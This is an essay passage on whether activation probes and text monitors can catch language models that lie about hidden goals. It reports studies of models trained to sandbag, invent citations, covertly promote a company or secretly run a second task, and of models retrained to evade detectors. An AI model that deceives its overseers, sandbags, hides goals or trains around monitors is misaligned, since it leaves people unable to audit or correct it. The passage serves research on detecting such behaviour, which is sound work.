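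A probe can also depend on what the model has written. Activations reflect the text a model is processing, so if that text mentions an intention to underperform, the probe may be detecting those words, in which case it adds little to reading the text. Soopal and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Boxo and colleagues in which a sandbagging probe's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.57 on models that never stated their intention.

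### When the same denial is true or false

Access to a model's internals would be most useful when two models say the same thing and only one of them is lying. To test a detector on such cases, researchers have to know what the models believe. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that a model trained to say the sky is green may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may have learned the reply as a reflex. The paper also found little evidence that earlier test models believed the opposite of what they said.

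They therefore trained 13 new models to hide something, such as a habit of inventing citations, and kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning revealed the belief it went on to deny. Two kinds of probe that had worked well on models instructed to lie did much worse on these. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for one and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the other, where guessing scores 0.5. Part of the problem was that the cutoff, which was based on ordinary conversations, was in the wrong place. The first probe still had an AUC of 0.75, so it tended to rank lies above honest answers.

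A language model that read the written reasoning did better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours this model because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

Better probes have since recovered much of the lost accuracy. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, roughly half of which contained a falsehood. In most of the conversations with a falsehood, the model contradicted something established earlier, so the researchers could label them without examining the model. They tested the probes on eight models that denied having a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues.

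In one comparison, two models each denied having a particular goal, and the denial was true for only one of them. With the written reasoning removed, the two denials could not be told apart from the text, but the probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995. The researchers also compared each model's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it did not have. The AUC was above 0.9 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two more.

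The exception was the model that sandbagged on maths, with an AUC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe, when asked, that it has the goal. After they added an example of its sandbagging to the conversation, the AUC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible but hard to square with their selection of denials, since they kept only those that looked like lies based on the model's written reasoning. In a real audit, the examiner would not have a known example of sandbagging to add.

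Examiners may not need activations to get most of this information. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked the models whether they had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities they gave to "yes" and "no". This measure had a median AUC of 0.913 across the eight models, against 0.908 for the probe. A model can therefore deny something while these probabilities indicate that the denial is false. Obtaining the probabilities requires less access than recording activations.

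Probes had a clearer advantage in monitoring AI agents secretly carrying out a second task. The best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. The difference was larger at a strict cutoff of 1% false positives, where the best probe on one large model flagged at least 25 percentage points more of the suspect steps than a text-based monitor did.

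The examiner also has to observe the model in the right situation. One of the eight models promoted a fictional company, but only to business customers. The probe flagged 94% of its false denials to those customers but only 2% of its denials to everyone else. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that, with other users, the model in some sense "believes" it has no hidden goal. An examiner who posed as an ordinary user would have learned almost nothing from the probe.

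### Training against the detector

None of these results shows how well a probe works on a model trained to evade it. The auditing game's rules prohibited such training, and Cooney and colleagues list its absence as a limitation. Detection was much worse in experiments that did train models against a detector. When Soopal and colleagues retrained models against a detector that read only text, its AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.560, even though the models were still hiding their ability. They also cite several studies in which models evaded activation probes, including probes not used in the models' training.

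A measure stays hard for an informed respondent to fool only while nothing trains the respondent against it. The same weights produce a model's answers and its activations, so training can change both. Whether a probe of the activations still works depends on how the developer has used it, as well as on where in the model it measures.

People can train against physiological tests too, but much less thoroughly. Three days of feedback gave volunteers only slow control over their pupils, and people who practise countermeasures in a Concealed Information Test mostly change their responses to the irrelevant items. The accident claimant cannot change how his hearing nerve responds to a click. By contrast, Soopal and colleagues could retrain a model in less than four minutes on one machine. Their probes also often failed on a second copy of the same model trained with a different random seed, whereas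 a hearing test developed on one group of people works on others because human bodies are similar enough.

A developer can weaken a probe without meaning to. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention several incidents in which developers accidentally put training pressure on models' written reasoning, which other monitors rely on. The same could happen to probes. Keeping the probe's scores out of training helps, but it doesn't remove the problem if the developer also uses the probe to decide which models to release. Suppose every version of a model is deceptive and the probe misses 10% of them. If the developer discards each flagged version and trains another, the chance that one passes within ten independent attempts is 65%.
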